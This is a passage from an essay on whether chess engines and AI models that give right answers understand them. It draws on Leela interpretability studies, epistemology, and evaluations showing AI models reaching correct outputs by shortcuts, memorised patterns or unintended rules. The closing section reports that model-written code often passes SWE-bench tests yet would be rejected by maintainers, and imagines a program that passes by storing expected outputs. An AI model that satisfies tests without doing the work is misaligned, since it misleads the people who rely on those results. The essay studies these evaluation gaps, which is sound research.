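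The two outputs share almost the entire network, and the same interventions also lowered the value output's estimate of the chance of winning. In these puzzles, information about later moves contributed to both the right move and a favourable evaluation.

### The dispute over look-ahead

A critic tried Leela's network on another set of hard puzzles and concluded that deliberate calculation contributed little to its strength. One of the researchers replied in an online exchange that these puzzles were probably too hard, and that Leela might often have found the first move by luck, because it looked natural, without detecting why it worked.

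The researcher predicted that, if so, Leela would get some of the later moves wrong even after a right first move. The researcher also predicted, with less confidence, that a right first move might be little evidence of whether the later moves would be right.

We cannot tell from these 22,500 puzzles how often Leela finds the first move and then goes wrong, as Crafty did in Zakhodyakin's study, because the selection required Leela to get all the solver's moves right. The results show how the network reaches a move in puzzles it can solve completely.

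The selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the chosen puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a piece there. In the other 17% of the chosen puzzles, the effects were weaker, and the single connection in layer 12 no longer mattered more than the other weights in its head.

The disagreement is narrower than it seems, because the researcher accepted that look-ahead might explain only a small part of Leela's strength and that most of the network probably stores patterns. But the experiments show that later moves affect Leela's choice of move in some difficult positions, so pattern recognition that ignores them can't be the whole explanation.

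Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh half-moves. The signal weakened with distance, and the probe's accuracy for the seventh was low, though still better than on a random network. Different attention heads mattered in different kinds of position. The head in layer 12 was most important when the line led to checkmate, while another was more active in lines that did not.

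Jenner and colleagues had traced only one line of play in each puzzle. Cruz added 609 puzzles in which Leela divided its probability about equally between two good first moves. Replacing the network's internal numbers for a square in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, even when the square belonged to the later move. We would expect this if the network compares alternatives. Cruz could not determine whether the network was planning or matching patterns in a sophisticated way, because both could produce these effects.

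### Moves that the last layers reject

Researchers can also follow a choice of move as it develops, because the network updates its numbers layer by layer. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) took the numbers after each layer of the same Leela network and passed them directly to the policy output, skipping the remaining layers. This produced a list of preferred moves for every layer.

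Versions of the network that stopped at later layers played much better chess. In a tournament between them, the version that stopped after layer 10 was rated 1082, the one that stopped after layer 13 was rated 1670, and the full network was rated 2268. In one mate-in-two puzzle, the top choice changed across the layers from a queen move to captures, then to checks, and then to a quiet rook move. The winning knight sacrifice ranked first only in the final output.

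In other puzzles, a middle layer preferred the right move but the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues called these *forgotten puzzles*. Using filters like those of the earlier study, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and the network chose a quiet move instead in 68.3%.

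In 97.0% of these puzzles, the value output gave a better winning chance after the correct move than after the move the network chose. This is the reverse of the Penrose position, because here the evaluation favors the right move and the policy output selects another. A program that tried both moves and compared their values would nearly always correct the mistake. Leela's search does something similar, and the full engine solved forgotten puzzles when it had enough time.

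A middle layer may favour the right move by accident. About three-quarters of the winning moves were checks, a similar share were captures, and the early and middle layers tend to favour such moves anyway. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles and found similar but weaker effects. In the puzzles where look-ahead was present and the right move still ranked first just before the last layer, cutting the single connection in layer 12 removed the move from first place in 29.9% of them. Look-ahead clearly contributed to some of the solutions, but in most cases the move stayed first without that connection.

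The researchers suspected that a learned habit of safe play overrode the sacrifices. To test this, they shifted the activations in layer 13 so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. At the best setting, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed, but failed 129 it had previously solved. With the same change, it also solved 71.7% of the separate collection of forgotten puzzles.

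The result supports their explanation, but sacrifices work more often in puzzles than in ordinary games, so a less cautious network might play worse overall. The researchers measured caution with the hand-written evaluation terms of an old Stockfish version, which may not match what Leela's network represents. They also tested the cause in only one network.

When the researchers ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, it spent an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move. If such positions had come up in training, the network would have learned from those visits to play the sacrifice. Its mistake probably comes from caution it learned in ordinary games, where caution usually works.

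All three studies of Leela's network used puzzles with a winning line. A player defending a fortress has no winning line, so the studies don't show what happens inside a network when its policy output keeps the fortress intact while its value output indicates a loss. Researchers could use the same methods to find out, for instance by altering the numbers for the squares of the locked pawns and checking whether both outputs change.

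### Explanations that fit the move

Activations mean little to a chess player, who would want to hear that a move weakens the enemy king or traps a bishop. Press and Golubev's BinProp method produces such explanations automatically. A language model writes short programs that each check a position for a particular feature, or *motif*. BinProp keeps the motifs that are more common in positions the engine scores well, then looks for those that distinguish Stockfish's best move from a weaker one.

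The test compares positions that arise a few moves after the best move with positions that arise a few moves after the weaker one. A good motif is present in the first group and absent from the second. To rule out coincidences, the test adds a third group, in which the player makes the best move but later gives the advantage away. "Black has a pawn on d6" might separate the first two groups perfectly, but it fails if the pawn is still there after the advantage has gone. The motif's score is its lowest accuracy on the three groups, each of which has eight new positions.

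Press and Golubev tested eight language models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 averaged 3.1% when they simply asked it for motifs and 29.6% with BinProp, the highest result for chess. That is still lower than the average of about 35% that a program would get by tossing a coin for every position. The coin-tossing program would score higher because its mistakes would be spread over the three groups, whereas a real motif often gets a whole group wrong.

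Fifteen titled players also compared explanations with and without BinProp. They preferred the ones with BinProp in 59.9% of 232 judgements, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the players may have had no real preference. Players who judged the same question agreed only 63% of the time.

Press and Golubev write that they measure how well the ideas carry over to new positions, "not whether they reproduce the engine's internal reasoning". BinProp uses Stockfish's lines and scores but doesn't examine how the engine calculated them. Another engine with the same lines and scores would get the same explanation even if it worked differently. Language models' accounts of their own reasoning raise a similar problem, because an account can fit the answer without describing how the model reached it.

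A motif can also fit a wrong evaluation, because the method uses engine scores to decide which positions are good. In the method's collection of 200,000 positions, the player to move was ahead in material in 61.5% of the positions with a winning score, compared with 5.5% of those with a losing score. Being ahead in material would also fit the engines' wrong scores in the Penrose position.

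## Whether a right move with a wrong evaluation counts as understanding

Engines kept the draw in the Penrose position while scoring it as lost, and eleven older programs did the same on the first move of Zakhodyakin's study. Whether they understood either position depends on what "understand" means. A player might know that a position is drawn, know which moves keep the draw, or cope when the position changes. A player can have one of these abilities without the others. Philosophers have long studied similar gaps between being right and having good reasons, mostly in examples about people.

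### Right by luck

A traditional definition treats knowledge as justified true belief, meaning a true belief held for good reason. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, argued that this is not enough. Futility Closet's *The Gettier Problem* (2011) quotes the end of his best-known example. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job, and he has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket too. His conclusion is true and justified, but he doesn't know it, because he reached it through a false belief about Jones.

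Smith and an engine in the Penrose position both get something right despite an error, but Smith ends up with a true belief, while the engine only finds the right move, and a move is neither true nor false. The engine's evaluation, the nearest thing it has to a belief about the result, is false.

The comparison works better if we treat the engine's choice as a belief that one move is better than another. In the Penrose position, this belief is true and doesn't depend on luck. Fritz 12 ranked the king moves above the pawn moves because it had correctly calculated that the pawn moves allow checkmate. The false score of −33.56 for the king moves hardly mattered, because any score better than the one for being checkmated would have led to the same choice.

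Zakhodyakin's study is closer to the coin example, in which Smith reached a true conclusion through a false belief. If Albillo was right about the programs, they ranked 1.g5+ first as a way to delay a loss. But the position was not lost, and the move was good because it began the cage around Black's king.

A correct evaluation can also be lucky. Chiron 2 correctly scored Illescas's study 0.00, but its displayed line contained Black's easier reply instead of the difficult one. If it scored the study as a draw only because it underestimated the difficult reply, its evaluation was true by luck, as Smith's belief was. We can't tell from the display, because an engine that scores both replies 0.00 will still show only one.

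### Success through competence

In 3:16 AM's *The Virtue Epistemologist*, the philosopher Ernest Sosa calls an attempt *apt* if its success "manifests the agent's pertinent competence". Suppose a skilled archer shoots well, but one gust of wind blows the arrow off course and a second blows it back onto the target. The shot isn't apt because the arrow hit the target due to the wind rather than the archer's skill.

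Whether White's play in the Penrose position is apt depends on which competence we mean. Engines are very good at finding checkmates, so they leave White's pawns alone and keep the draw. Their play is apt as a way of avoiding checkmate, but not as recognition of a fortress, because they don't recognise one.

In Zakhodyakin's study, Crafty's first move, 1.g5+, was not apt even as an attempt to draw. If Crafty played it to delay the promotion, the move showed skill at delaying and kept the draw only as a side effect. Crafty gave up the draw on its next move.

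Sosa's approach also covers people who misjudge their own chances. *The Routledge Handbook of Virtue Epistemology* describes Diana, a hunter who shoots at distant prey in poor visibility and a strong wind. She will probably miss and should wait for a better target, but she hits the prey through skill. The shot is apt, but her decision to take it was bad, so she falls short of what Sosa calls *reflective* aptness. An engine that defends the Penrose position while scoring it as lost similarly combines good execution with bad judgement, though it underrates its chances rather than overrating them as Diana does.

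A wrong evaluation matters more when the player has more choice. Sosa points out that judging risk matters little in competitive archery, where archers have almost no choice of shot, but a great deal in hunting. White in the Penrose position is like the competitive archer, because the only sensible plan is to keep moving the king. Black is like the hunter and has to decide whether to accept a draw or take risks to avoid one, a decision Rybka got wrong against Nakamura.

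Sosa also thinks that competence depends on circumstances. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his *Epistemic Explanations* gives his example of a skilled driver, who also needs to be awake and sober, with a sound road and good weather. Counting material is a skill of this kind. It usually works when the pieces can move, so its failure in a fortress doesn't mean the engine evaluates positions badly in general. But a good driver notices ice and slows down, whereas the engines scored the fortress as confidently as an ordinary position.

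### Knowing why

Someone can know that something is true without understanding why. Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, discusses an example from Duncan Pritchard in which a house burns down and the fire chief tells a young boy that faulty wiring caused the fire. Pritchard says that the boy knows the cause but doesn't understand why the house burned down, because he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire.

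In a similar example from Alison Hills, someone accepts, on the word of a reliable authority, that eating meat is wrong because animals suffer on modern farms. This person may have no answer when asked about fish, or about animals kept in better conditions. Hills concludes that a person can know the reason for something without understanding it. She defended this view again in 2016. Morita (2024) lists her among the philosophers who deny that understanding why is just knowledge of a fact, in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*.

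Grimm replies that the boy could know the cause in two ways. He might simply accept the chief's words, or he might grasp that the house would not have burned down if the wiring had been sound. In the second case he has some understanding, though the chief has much more. For Grimm, understanding means grasping how one thing depends on another. It comes in degrees, and people show it by being able to answer questions about what would happen if things were different. The dependence doesn't have to be physical causation, so the account also covers chess, where the result depends on the rules and the placement of the pieces.

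Grimm and Hills disagree about what knowing a cause involves, but both provide the same practical test, which is to change the case and see whether the answer changes correctly. Several trials described earlier amount to tests of this kind:

| Change | Correct answer | What the engines did |
|---|---|---|
| In the Penrose position, White moves a pawn instead of the king | Black wins | Fritz 12 found the checkmates |
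| Two of Black's three bishops disappear | Still a draw | Fritz 13 recognised the draw within seconds |
| White has extra pawns, as in Rusz's version | White can win | Komodo found the win; a Stockfish variant did not in five minutes |
| In Zakhodyakin's study, White's king is on h4 instead of h5 when the pawn reaches g6 | Black's king escapes | Crafty played into this position |
| The cage appears in a new setting, Chekhover's study | 1.Bg4 draws | All five programs chose a losing move |

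By this test, the engines partly understood the Penrose position. They could work out why the pawn moves lose, but not why the king moves draw. In Zakhodyakin's study, Chess Genius 5.0 found the moves that build the cage, but there is little sign that it or any other program understood why the cage holds.

A correct evaluation isn't enough to show understanding. Komodo and Houdini eventually scored the Penrose position 0.00, but only because of the fifty-move rule. Without that rule, Black still couldn't win, but the engines would probably have kept scoring the position as lost for White.

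Luck seems to undermine understanding less than it undermines knowledge. Jonathan Kvanvig, another philosopher whom Grimm discusses, imagines someone who enters a room full of falsified history books and happens to pick the only accurate one. The reader learns from it why the Comanche dominated the southern plains in the 18th century. Kvanvig thinks the reader could understand this even if luck prevents them from knowing it. Morita draws a related distinction, that we should judge knowledge by how people came to believe something and understanding by what they have achieved.

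A chess student who happened to pick the one good book on fortresses could likewise understand Zakhodyakin's cage. Crafty's luck was different because it found a good move by accident and gained nothing that would help it find the next one.

### Does the evaluation have to be true?

A defender of the engines can object that an evaluation might be a tool for ranking moves. If so, it isn't a claim about the game's result and can't be false in the way a belief can.

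The mathematics partly supports this reading. Minimax's choice of move depends only on how the scores compare. In the example at the start, moves A, B and C were worth +0.3, −1.0 and −2.0. If we subtract 30 from every score, they become −29.7, −31 and −32, which look disastrous for White, but the engine still plays A. Stockfish's recalibration in September 2026 was a change of this kind.

But some scores are fixed, such as the 0.00 for a repetition. Suppose White also has a fourth move that repeats the position. With the original scores, the engine prefers A, at +0.3, to the repetition. If we subtract 30 from the estimates but leave the draw at 0.00, A scores −29.7 and the engine repeats. The number itself affects the choice here because the engine compares it with a known result. In that comparison, a positive score means "better than a draw", which can be false. The defence therefore works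 for White in the Penrose position, who would be glad of a repetition anyway, but not for Black, who may refuse one because of a false score.

It is also weaker for AlphaZero, whose search uses the size of its estimates as well as their order. In the earlier numerical example, a move with an average value of 0.10 and a bonus of 0.10 lost to a neglected move with an average of 0 and a bonus of 0.25. Multiplying both averages by five would have kept their order but raised the first move's total to 0.60, so the search would have tried that move again instead.

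A second defence is that understanding can be practical. A cyclist can stay upright without knowing how to explain it, and might even have a false theory about it. Grimm himself notes that many philosophers regard understanding as a kind of ability. By this standard, engines do very well in the Penrose position. According to Business Standard's chess column, a computer defending White will "flawlessly find the right moves and draw". CHESS 4.8 showed the same skill in the game Friedel recalled.

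The defence is convincing when a skill works across a range of cases. We say cyclists know how to ride because they can manage different roads and bicycles. The engines' skill in the Penrose position is reliable but narrow, because it consists of avoiding checkmate, which doesn't help when the defender has to sacrifice a piece to build the fortress.

The philosopher Catherine Elgin provides a third defence. She argues that scientists understand the world partly through "felicitous falsehoods", such as simplified models they know to be inaccurate. One common model of a gas falsely treats its molecules as points that don't attract each other, but it helps explain why the pressure rises when we compress the gas. Chess players use a similar falsehood when they say a queen is worth nine pawns. This isn't true in every position, but it helps explain why a player who wins a queen usually wins the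 game. If understanding can include falsehoods, an engine's false evaluation doesn't prove that the engine lacks understanding.

Elgin's argument also helps explain what goes wrong in a fortress. A simplified model is useful because it draws attention to something that matters, but a score of −33 in the Penrose position reflects Black's extra material, which hardly matters there. Physicists also know roughly when their gas model stops working, for instance at very high pressure, whereas the engines had no warning that their scores were unreliable in fortresses.

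It isn't clear that Elgin gives the falsehoods themselves so much credit. According to *Partial truth versus felicitous falsehoods*, her view is best read as saying that they are useful instruments but don't provide understanding on their own. On that reading, the nine-pawn rule would help a player understand chess without being part of what the player understands.

### Beliefs that predict behaviour

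We could also look at how the engine behaves instead of asking what its evaluation means. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, explained this approach by describing three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the *physical stance*, we would trace the electrical processes in the machine, which is possible in principle but far too laborious. From the *design stance*, we would follow its program. From the *intentional stance*, we would assume that it wants to win and work out the most reasonable move given the information it has.

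Dennett thought that the third method was often the only practical one, because the best programs had become so complex that even their designers could not predict the moves from the code. He called doubts about whether the computer "really" has beliefs misplaced, because ascribing beliefs to it requires only that doing so lets us predict its moves. Mind Hacks' *Dennett on chess and artificial intelligence* (2007) explains that he also considered it irrelevant that a computer plays chess by different means from a person.

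Dennett's approach doesn't give the engines a true belief about the Penrose position. When an engine plays White, we could say that it believes it is lost and wants to postpone checkmate, or that it believes the game is drawn and wants to keep the draw. Both descriptions predict king moves equally well. When an engine plays Black, believing that it is winning and believing that the game is drawn should lead to different moves. An engine that believes it is winning should avoid a repetition, even at some risk, and Penrose reported that programs on a low setting did so. Dennett allows for misinformation, so on his approach these programs had a false belief about the result.

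In Zakhodyakin's study, a player who wanted to complete the cage would put the bishop on f7 on the second move. Crafty chose g4 instead, which fits a player who thinks the game is lost and has no particular plan. Chess Genius 5.0 is harder to classify because its five correct moves fit either kind of player. Its play after the cage was complete would be better evidence.

Dennett also warned that predictions from the intentional stance fail where the design is weak, because they assume that the machine chooses well. A fortress exposes such a weakness. Anyone who knows that an engine counts material and can't search a hundred half-moves ahead can predict its mistake from the design stance, even without knowing the rest of the program. Nakamura and the other players who closed the position against Rybka were probably relying on this kind of knowledge.

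### Perfect play from a table

Judging by behaviour has a well-known problem. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block (1981) imagined a machine whose programmers have listed every sensible hour-long typed conversation. Each time a person types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types its next sentence. The machine could answer anything sensibly, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers had done all the thinking.

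Nobody could build this machine. Block considered a rough estimate of 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He argued that the machine only had to be conceivable, because he was attacking the idea that intelligence simply means the capacity to respond sensibly.

A seven-piece tablebase covers Zakhodyakin's study, so a program that looks up each position will keep the draw against any defence. It also gives the correct result throughout, even if we move a piece. Within its range, it evaluates changed positions better than any grandmaster. Yet the program only looks up entries, and most people would hesitate to say that it understands the cage. If they are right to hesitate, a program can give both the right move and the right evaluation without understanding the position.

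The comparison with Block's machine is not exact, because his programmers thought of every reply themselves, whereas a program derived the entries in a tablebase from the rules. The entries therefore don't depend on the programmers' judgement of each position. Dennett's example of a sheikh who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but can't read English is more suitable. The sheikh has the information only in a weak sense, and a tablebase on a disk is like his unread encyclopaedia. A program that consults the tablebase does use the information, but only one entry at a time, and no entry includes a reason for the result it lists.

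*Behaviorism and psychologism* answers Block by arguing that the conversation machine's use of language, rather than its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. A tester could look for a similar sign in chess by adding an eighth piece, such as a black pawn that can't move. The tablebase would have no entry for the position, but a player who understood the cage could work out whether the extra pawn mattered.

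Block thought a machine could be intelligent without working like a person. He imagined Martians who behave as we do but process information differently, and he thought denying their intelligence would be prejudice. He also distinguished machines that repeat stored answers from machines that learn and solve problems for themselves, which would have intelligence of their own. Stockfish searches most positions instead of looking them up, and AlphaZero learned its evaluations by playing, so the toaster comparison does not apply to them directly. His argument shows that good play doesn't prove understanding, so evidence about an engine's inner workings, such as the experiments on Leela's network, is relevant.

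### Three answers for each player

Much of the disagreement disappears if we ask separately whether a player knows the result, knows what to do, and would cope with a changed position:

| Player and position | Knows the result? | Knows what to do? | Copes with changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong engines as White in the Penrose position | Not until the fifty-move limit comes within their search | Yes | Sometimes |
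| Crafty 12.7 in Zakhodyakin's study | No | Only on the first move | No |
| Chess Genius 5.0 in Zakhodyakin's study | No | For five moves; unclear afterwards | No, it failed Chekhover's study |
| A program that uses a seven-piece tablebase in Zakhodyakin's study | Yes | Yes | Yes, up to seven pieces |
| AlphaZero after practice on the Penrose position | Yes | Yes | Poorly, if the structure is unfamiliar |

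The last answer about AlphaZero comes from the separate trial in which it practised only on other fortresses.

None of the engines that scored these positions as lost understood them as fortresses. The engines in the Penrose position did know how to defend it, however, and their success was not luck. Crafty neither understood its position as a fortress nor knew how to defend it beyond the first move.

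An engine's evaluation can also be right when its suggested move is wrong. In Leela's "forgotten puzzles", the value output usually favoured the right move, but the policy output did not. Leela did better on both in its 2025 game against Stockfish, if The Spectator's account is correct. Stockfish evaluated the position as almost certainly won for White, while Leela's evaluation was reportedly less extreme because it had foreseen the queen sacrifice. One game can't show how Leela would handle other fortresses.

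The answer that matters depends on what someone wants from the engine. An opponent mainly has to worry about its moves. A student analysing a game with it needs accurate evaluations, because they could wrongly conclude from a score of −33 that a sound defence had failed. Anyone who wants to rely on the engine in unfamiliar positions needs the third answer.

### The same standard for people

People also choose good moves for bad reasons. A beginner who gives check whenever possible will play 1.g5+ in Zakhodyakin's study, just as the eleven programs did. We wouldn't say the beginner understood the fortress, and the next move would probably show that they didn't. A club player who feels sure of defeat in the Penrose position might still shuffle the king because every pawn move looks worse. Like the engines, this player wouldn't know the result but would know enough about what to do. The mistake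 could do a person more harm, however, because someone who thinks a drawn game is lost may resign.

A player's excellent moves may not be their own. Block imagines Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once, with Black against one and White against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so the two are playing each other. Jones appears to play brilliantly but contributes nothing. Players who memorise an opening do something similar, to a lesser degree. They may know the best moves and who stands better, but not know what to do as soon as the opponent plays something unexpected. Their explanations don't always help us judge whether they understand the moves, because a player can repeat an explanation from a book, as the boy might repeat what the fire chief told him.

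Strong players can also understand fortresses in general and be wrong about a particular one. Illescas was wrong about the 2006 version of his own study, and Lamford's position probably misleads people in the same way. If Illescas understood fortresses despite his mistake, we can't treat a single wrong evaluation as proof that an engine doesn't understand them.

But Illescas corrected his mistake when he found one strong reply, and he could use what he had learned in other positions. Komodo and Houdini also corrected their evaluation of the Penrose position but did not learn from this, so they would misjudge the position again in the next game.

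## Right answers reached by wrong routes in tests of AI models

Most tests of AI models report the share of questions answered correctly. They have the same weakness as move scoring in chess, because a lucky guess, a memorised answer and a sound solution all get the same mark. Several recent studies have tried to measure how often models reach right answers by wrong routes.

### Language models on chess

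A *language model*, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, is a network trained to continue text. It has no built-in board or list of legal moves, so it has to work out from a line of text where the pieces are before it can choose a move.

Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025), in *ChessQA*, tested fifteen language models on 3,500 chess questions, ranging from listing legal moves to choosing the best comment on a position. Finding moves and judging positions are separate categories. In the 900 short-tactics questions, taken from Lichess puzzles, the model has to name the best move, and only the first move of the solution counts, as in Crafty's test code. In the 500 position-judgement questions, the model has to pick Stockfish's evaluation from five options: −400, −200, 0, +200 and +400 centipawns.

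GPT-5 did best when it could reason at length before answering, getting 79.3% of all questions right. It scored 97% on the rules and the placement of the pieces, but only 40% on position judgement. Guessing would give 20%, so a model could reach 40% by knowing a quarter of the answers and guessing the rest. Short tactics were the hardest category overall, averaging 17.4%.

These results don't show how often a model finds the right move but misjudges the position, because the two categories use different positions. A tester could find out by asking for both the best move and an evaluation in each puzzle. The answer key for position judgement is Stockfish's evaluation rather than the true value. If one of the positions were a fortress that Stockfish scored at +400, a model that recognised the draw would be marked wrong.

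Wen and colleagues found that some of GPT-5's wrong answers contained sound analysis but ended in the wrong move. In some of these, the model overlooked that promoting a pawn to a lesser piece was better than promoting it to a queen. In others, it misread the board and analysed pieces that weren't there. Adding a list of the pieces to each question raised the overall score of a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 14.5% to 23.5%. Wrong answers, like right ones, may therefore be weak evidence of how well a model judges positions.

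### Familiar and unfamiliar positions

A language model may also produce a good move because its training text contained the position. Outsiders can't check this directly, since companies rarely publish their training data. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, worked around this by sorting positions by how likely they were to have appeared in a model's training data.

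The researchers used 500 positions of each of three kinds. The familiar positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. For the less familiar ones, a program played ten random moves for each side from the normal starting position, and the researchers discarded any resulting position that was in the database. For the novel ones, they put the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

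Stockfish then measured the *centipawn loss* of each move, which is how far the evaluation drops for the player who makes it. The researchers capped the loss at 1,000 and gave every illegal move the full 1,000. The table shows two models at their lowest reasoning settings:

| Positions | Gemini 3 Flash: average loss | Gemini 3 Flash: illegal moves | Claude Opus 4.6: average loss | Claude Opus 4.6: illegal moves |
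|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 14.0 | 0.2% | 34.8 | 2.2% |
| Less familiar | 207.2 | 8.2% | 434.1 | 17.0% |
| Novel | 728.6 | 51.6% | 829.7 | 72.0% |

Gemini made illegal moves in half of the novel positions, although a test using only familiar positions would have suggested that it played well and knew the rules. The rules are the same in every position, so a player who had fully learned them should not break them so often in novel ones. Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their strongest evidence that the models rely on familiar patterns. Claude's figures need some caution because they count as illegal the 14.4% of its answers that were not in valid notation. But the models also gave each move in another notation, and the researchers found the same pattern when they marked those versions.

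The centipawn losses are harder to interpret because random positions are often lopsided, with pieces under attack everywhere, so a single bad move can lose more centipawns than it would in an opening. Even Leela, which made no illegal moves, had average losses ranging from 3.91 to 53.73 centipawns across the three kinds of position. Part of the language models' decline must therefore come from the positions.

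GPT-5 did considerably better with moderate reasoning than with minimal reasoning. Its average loss fell by 77% in familiar positions, to about 12 centipawns, and by 65% in novel ones, to about 299. The researchers point out that the ratio of novel to familiar loss rose from 16 to 25, and suggest that reasoning mainly helps a model use what it already knows. But the difference between the two losses shrank from roughly 795 centipawns to 287, so by that measure the extra reasoning helped more in novel positions.

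For a tester, a right move in a familiar position is weak evidence, like the first move of Zakhodyakin's study.

### What chess researchers measure

Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, classified 84 groups of related chess studies from 2023 to 2026, covering people, engines and language models. They recorded which parts of a decision each one investigated and what evidence it used:

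| What the studies investigated or tested | Number out of 84 |
|---|---|
| Choosing a move or plan | 63 |
| Long-term planning | 17 |
| Generating candidate moves | 12 |
| Giving explanations | 9 |
| Whether explanations were correct or useful | 6 |
| Whether explanations were *faithful*, meaning that they matched how the decision was reached | 5 |

One study can appear in several rows. Of the 28 studies that involved language models, 16 measured the quality of the moves, 5 measured the quality of explanations and 4 measured the faithfulness of explanations.

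The counts describe what researchers chose to study, so they can't show whether the systems lacked the other abilities. Classifying the studies also took some judgement, and no second person independently repeated all of it. But differences as large as 63 to 5 are unlikely to disappear if a few studies change category.

Ciancarini and Pareschi warn against treating a strong move as evidence of planning. They cite Ruoss and colleagues, who trained a network on positions that an engine had scored. The network reached grandmaster strength without search, so a program can play a long series of excellent moves without examining future positions one by one.

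### Correct grids with the wrong rule

The same problem arises in the *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (ARC), a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, but is normally scored only on the finished grid.

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three models for the rule as well. They used ConceptARC, a simpler collection in which every puzzle is about one idea, such as "inside and outside". They sorted the stated rules into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that did not fit the examples.

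In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. The puzzle's designers had given each colour an arbitrary code number. Claude Sonnet 4 looked for the rarest numbers, put them in order and picked the second smallest. This rule fitted all the examples and produced the correct grid, but it would fail if someone renumbered the colours.

OpenAI's o3 got 75.6% of the 480 test grids right when it received them as text and could run short programs. About 27% of those correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. For people, who saw the puzzles as pictures, the figure was about 7%, but nearly a fifth of their rules were missing or too unclear to classify. Excluding those raises the figure to about 9%, still only a third of o3's.

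Marking the rules instead of the grids changes the comparison between the models as well. The percentages for text below follow from the study's breakdown of correct and incorrect grids:

| Model | Text: correct grid | Text: intended rule | Pictures: correct grid | Pictures: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57.3% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46.0% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
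| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57.5% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

On text, o3 was 20 points ahead of Claude in correct grids, but the two models stated the intended rule about equally often. With pictures, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. They often misread the grid's size or put an object slightly out of place. Marking only the grids therefore overstated how well o3 and Gemini found the intended rules from text, and understated how well all three models found them from pictures.

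These three models are from 2025, and newer ones may state the intended rule more often. The result still shows that two models with very different scores can be equally good at what the test was meant to measure.

### One correct grid or ten

A tester can also check whether a model is using a wrong rule by repeating the puzzle with new grids. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that generates such puzzles. It was used to make 1,600 puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids that all follow the same rule.

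The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.48% of the grids right. It solved at least one of the ten grids in 93.21% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23.17%. So only about 37% of its correct grids came from puzzles it solved completely. Someone who picked a correct grid at random and assumed the model could apply the rule every time would be wrong nearly two times in three.

If each grid had been an independent trial with a 63.48% chance of success, the model would have solved all ten grids in about 1% of the puzzles. It did so in more than twenty times as many, because it was reliable on some puzzles and poor on others.

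A model that fails on one grid may still have had the right rule and made a slip when writing out a large grid. A solver that knew the rule and completed each grid correctly 95% of the time would get all ten right in only 60% of the puzzles. Flawed puzzles are a less likely explanation, because Mondorf and colleagues checked the puzzles by hand and at least one model solved all ten grids in 68.88% of them.

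They also found that three examples may be too few to rule out shortcuts. A small network they trained only on these puzzles solved 2% of them completely. When they gave it 24 examples of each rule instead of three, it solved 58.3%.

### Final answers and proofs

Mathematics tests for AI models often ask for a number, because a program can mark it instantly. A three-digit number is hard to guess at random, but a solver may reach it by a habit that happens to work.

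Suppose a question asks for the largest possible value of xy, where x and y are at least zero and add up to 1. A solver who always sets the two numbers equal will try x = y = 1/2 and answer 1/4, which is correct. If the next question asks for the largest value of x² + y², the same habit gives 1/2, but the correct answer is 1, with x = 1 and y = 0.

A proof would expose the difference. Since y = 1 − x, the two expressions can be rewritten as

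xy = 1/4 − (x − 1/2)²

x² + y² = 1/2 + 2(x − 1/2)²

Because a square is never negative, setting the numbers equal makes the product as large as possible but the sum of squares as small as possible. Someone marking only the first answer would give full marks to a solver who set the numbers equal out of habit, as move scoring did for the programs that played 1.g5+ in Zakhodyakin's study. Marking the proof would reveal that the solver couldn't explain why the numbers should be equal.

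Olympiad competitions mark written proofs for this reason, and a correct answer without an argument earns few points. A test that marks proofs can also include problems that state the result to be proved, so there is no final answer to guess.

### Code that passes its tests

Programmers check code by running tests on it, and AI developers use such tests to measure models. *SWE-bench Verified* gives a model real problems from open-source software projects and counts a problem as solved if the changed code passes the project's tests. These tests cover only some of the situations the code must handle. In the extreme case, a program could pass by storing the expected output for every test, much as Block's machine stores a list of conversations.

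METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked developers whether they would accept the code that models had written. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four people who maintain the projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 contributions. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that they would have turned down roughly half of those that passed the tests. This figure already allows for the fact that maintainers' decisions vary. ("PRs" are pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code.)

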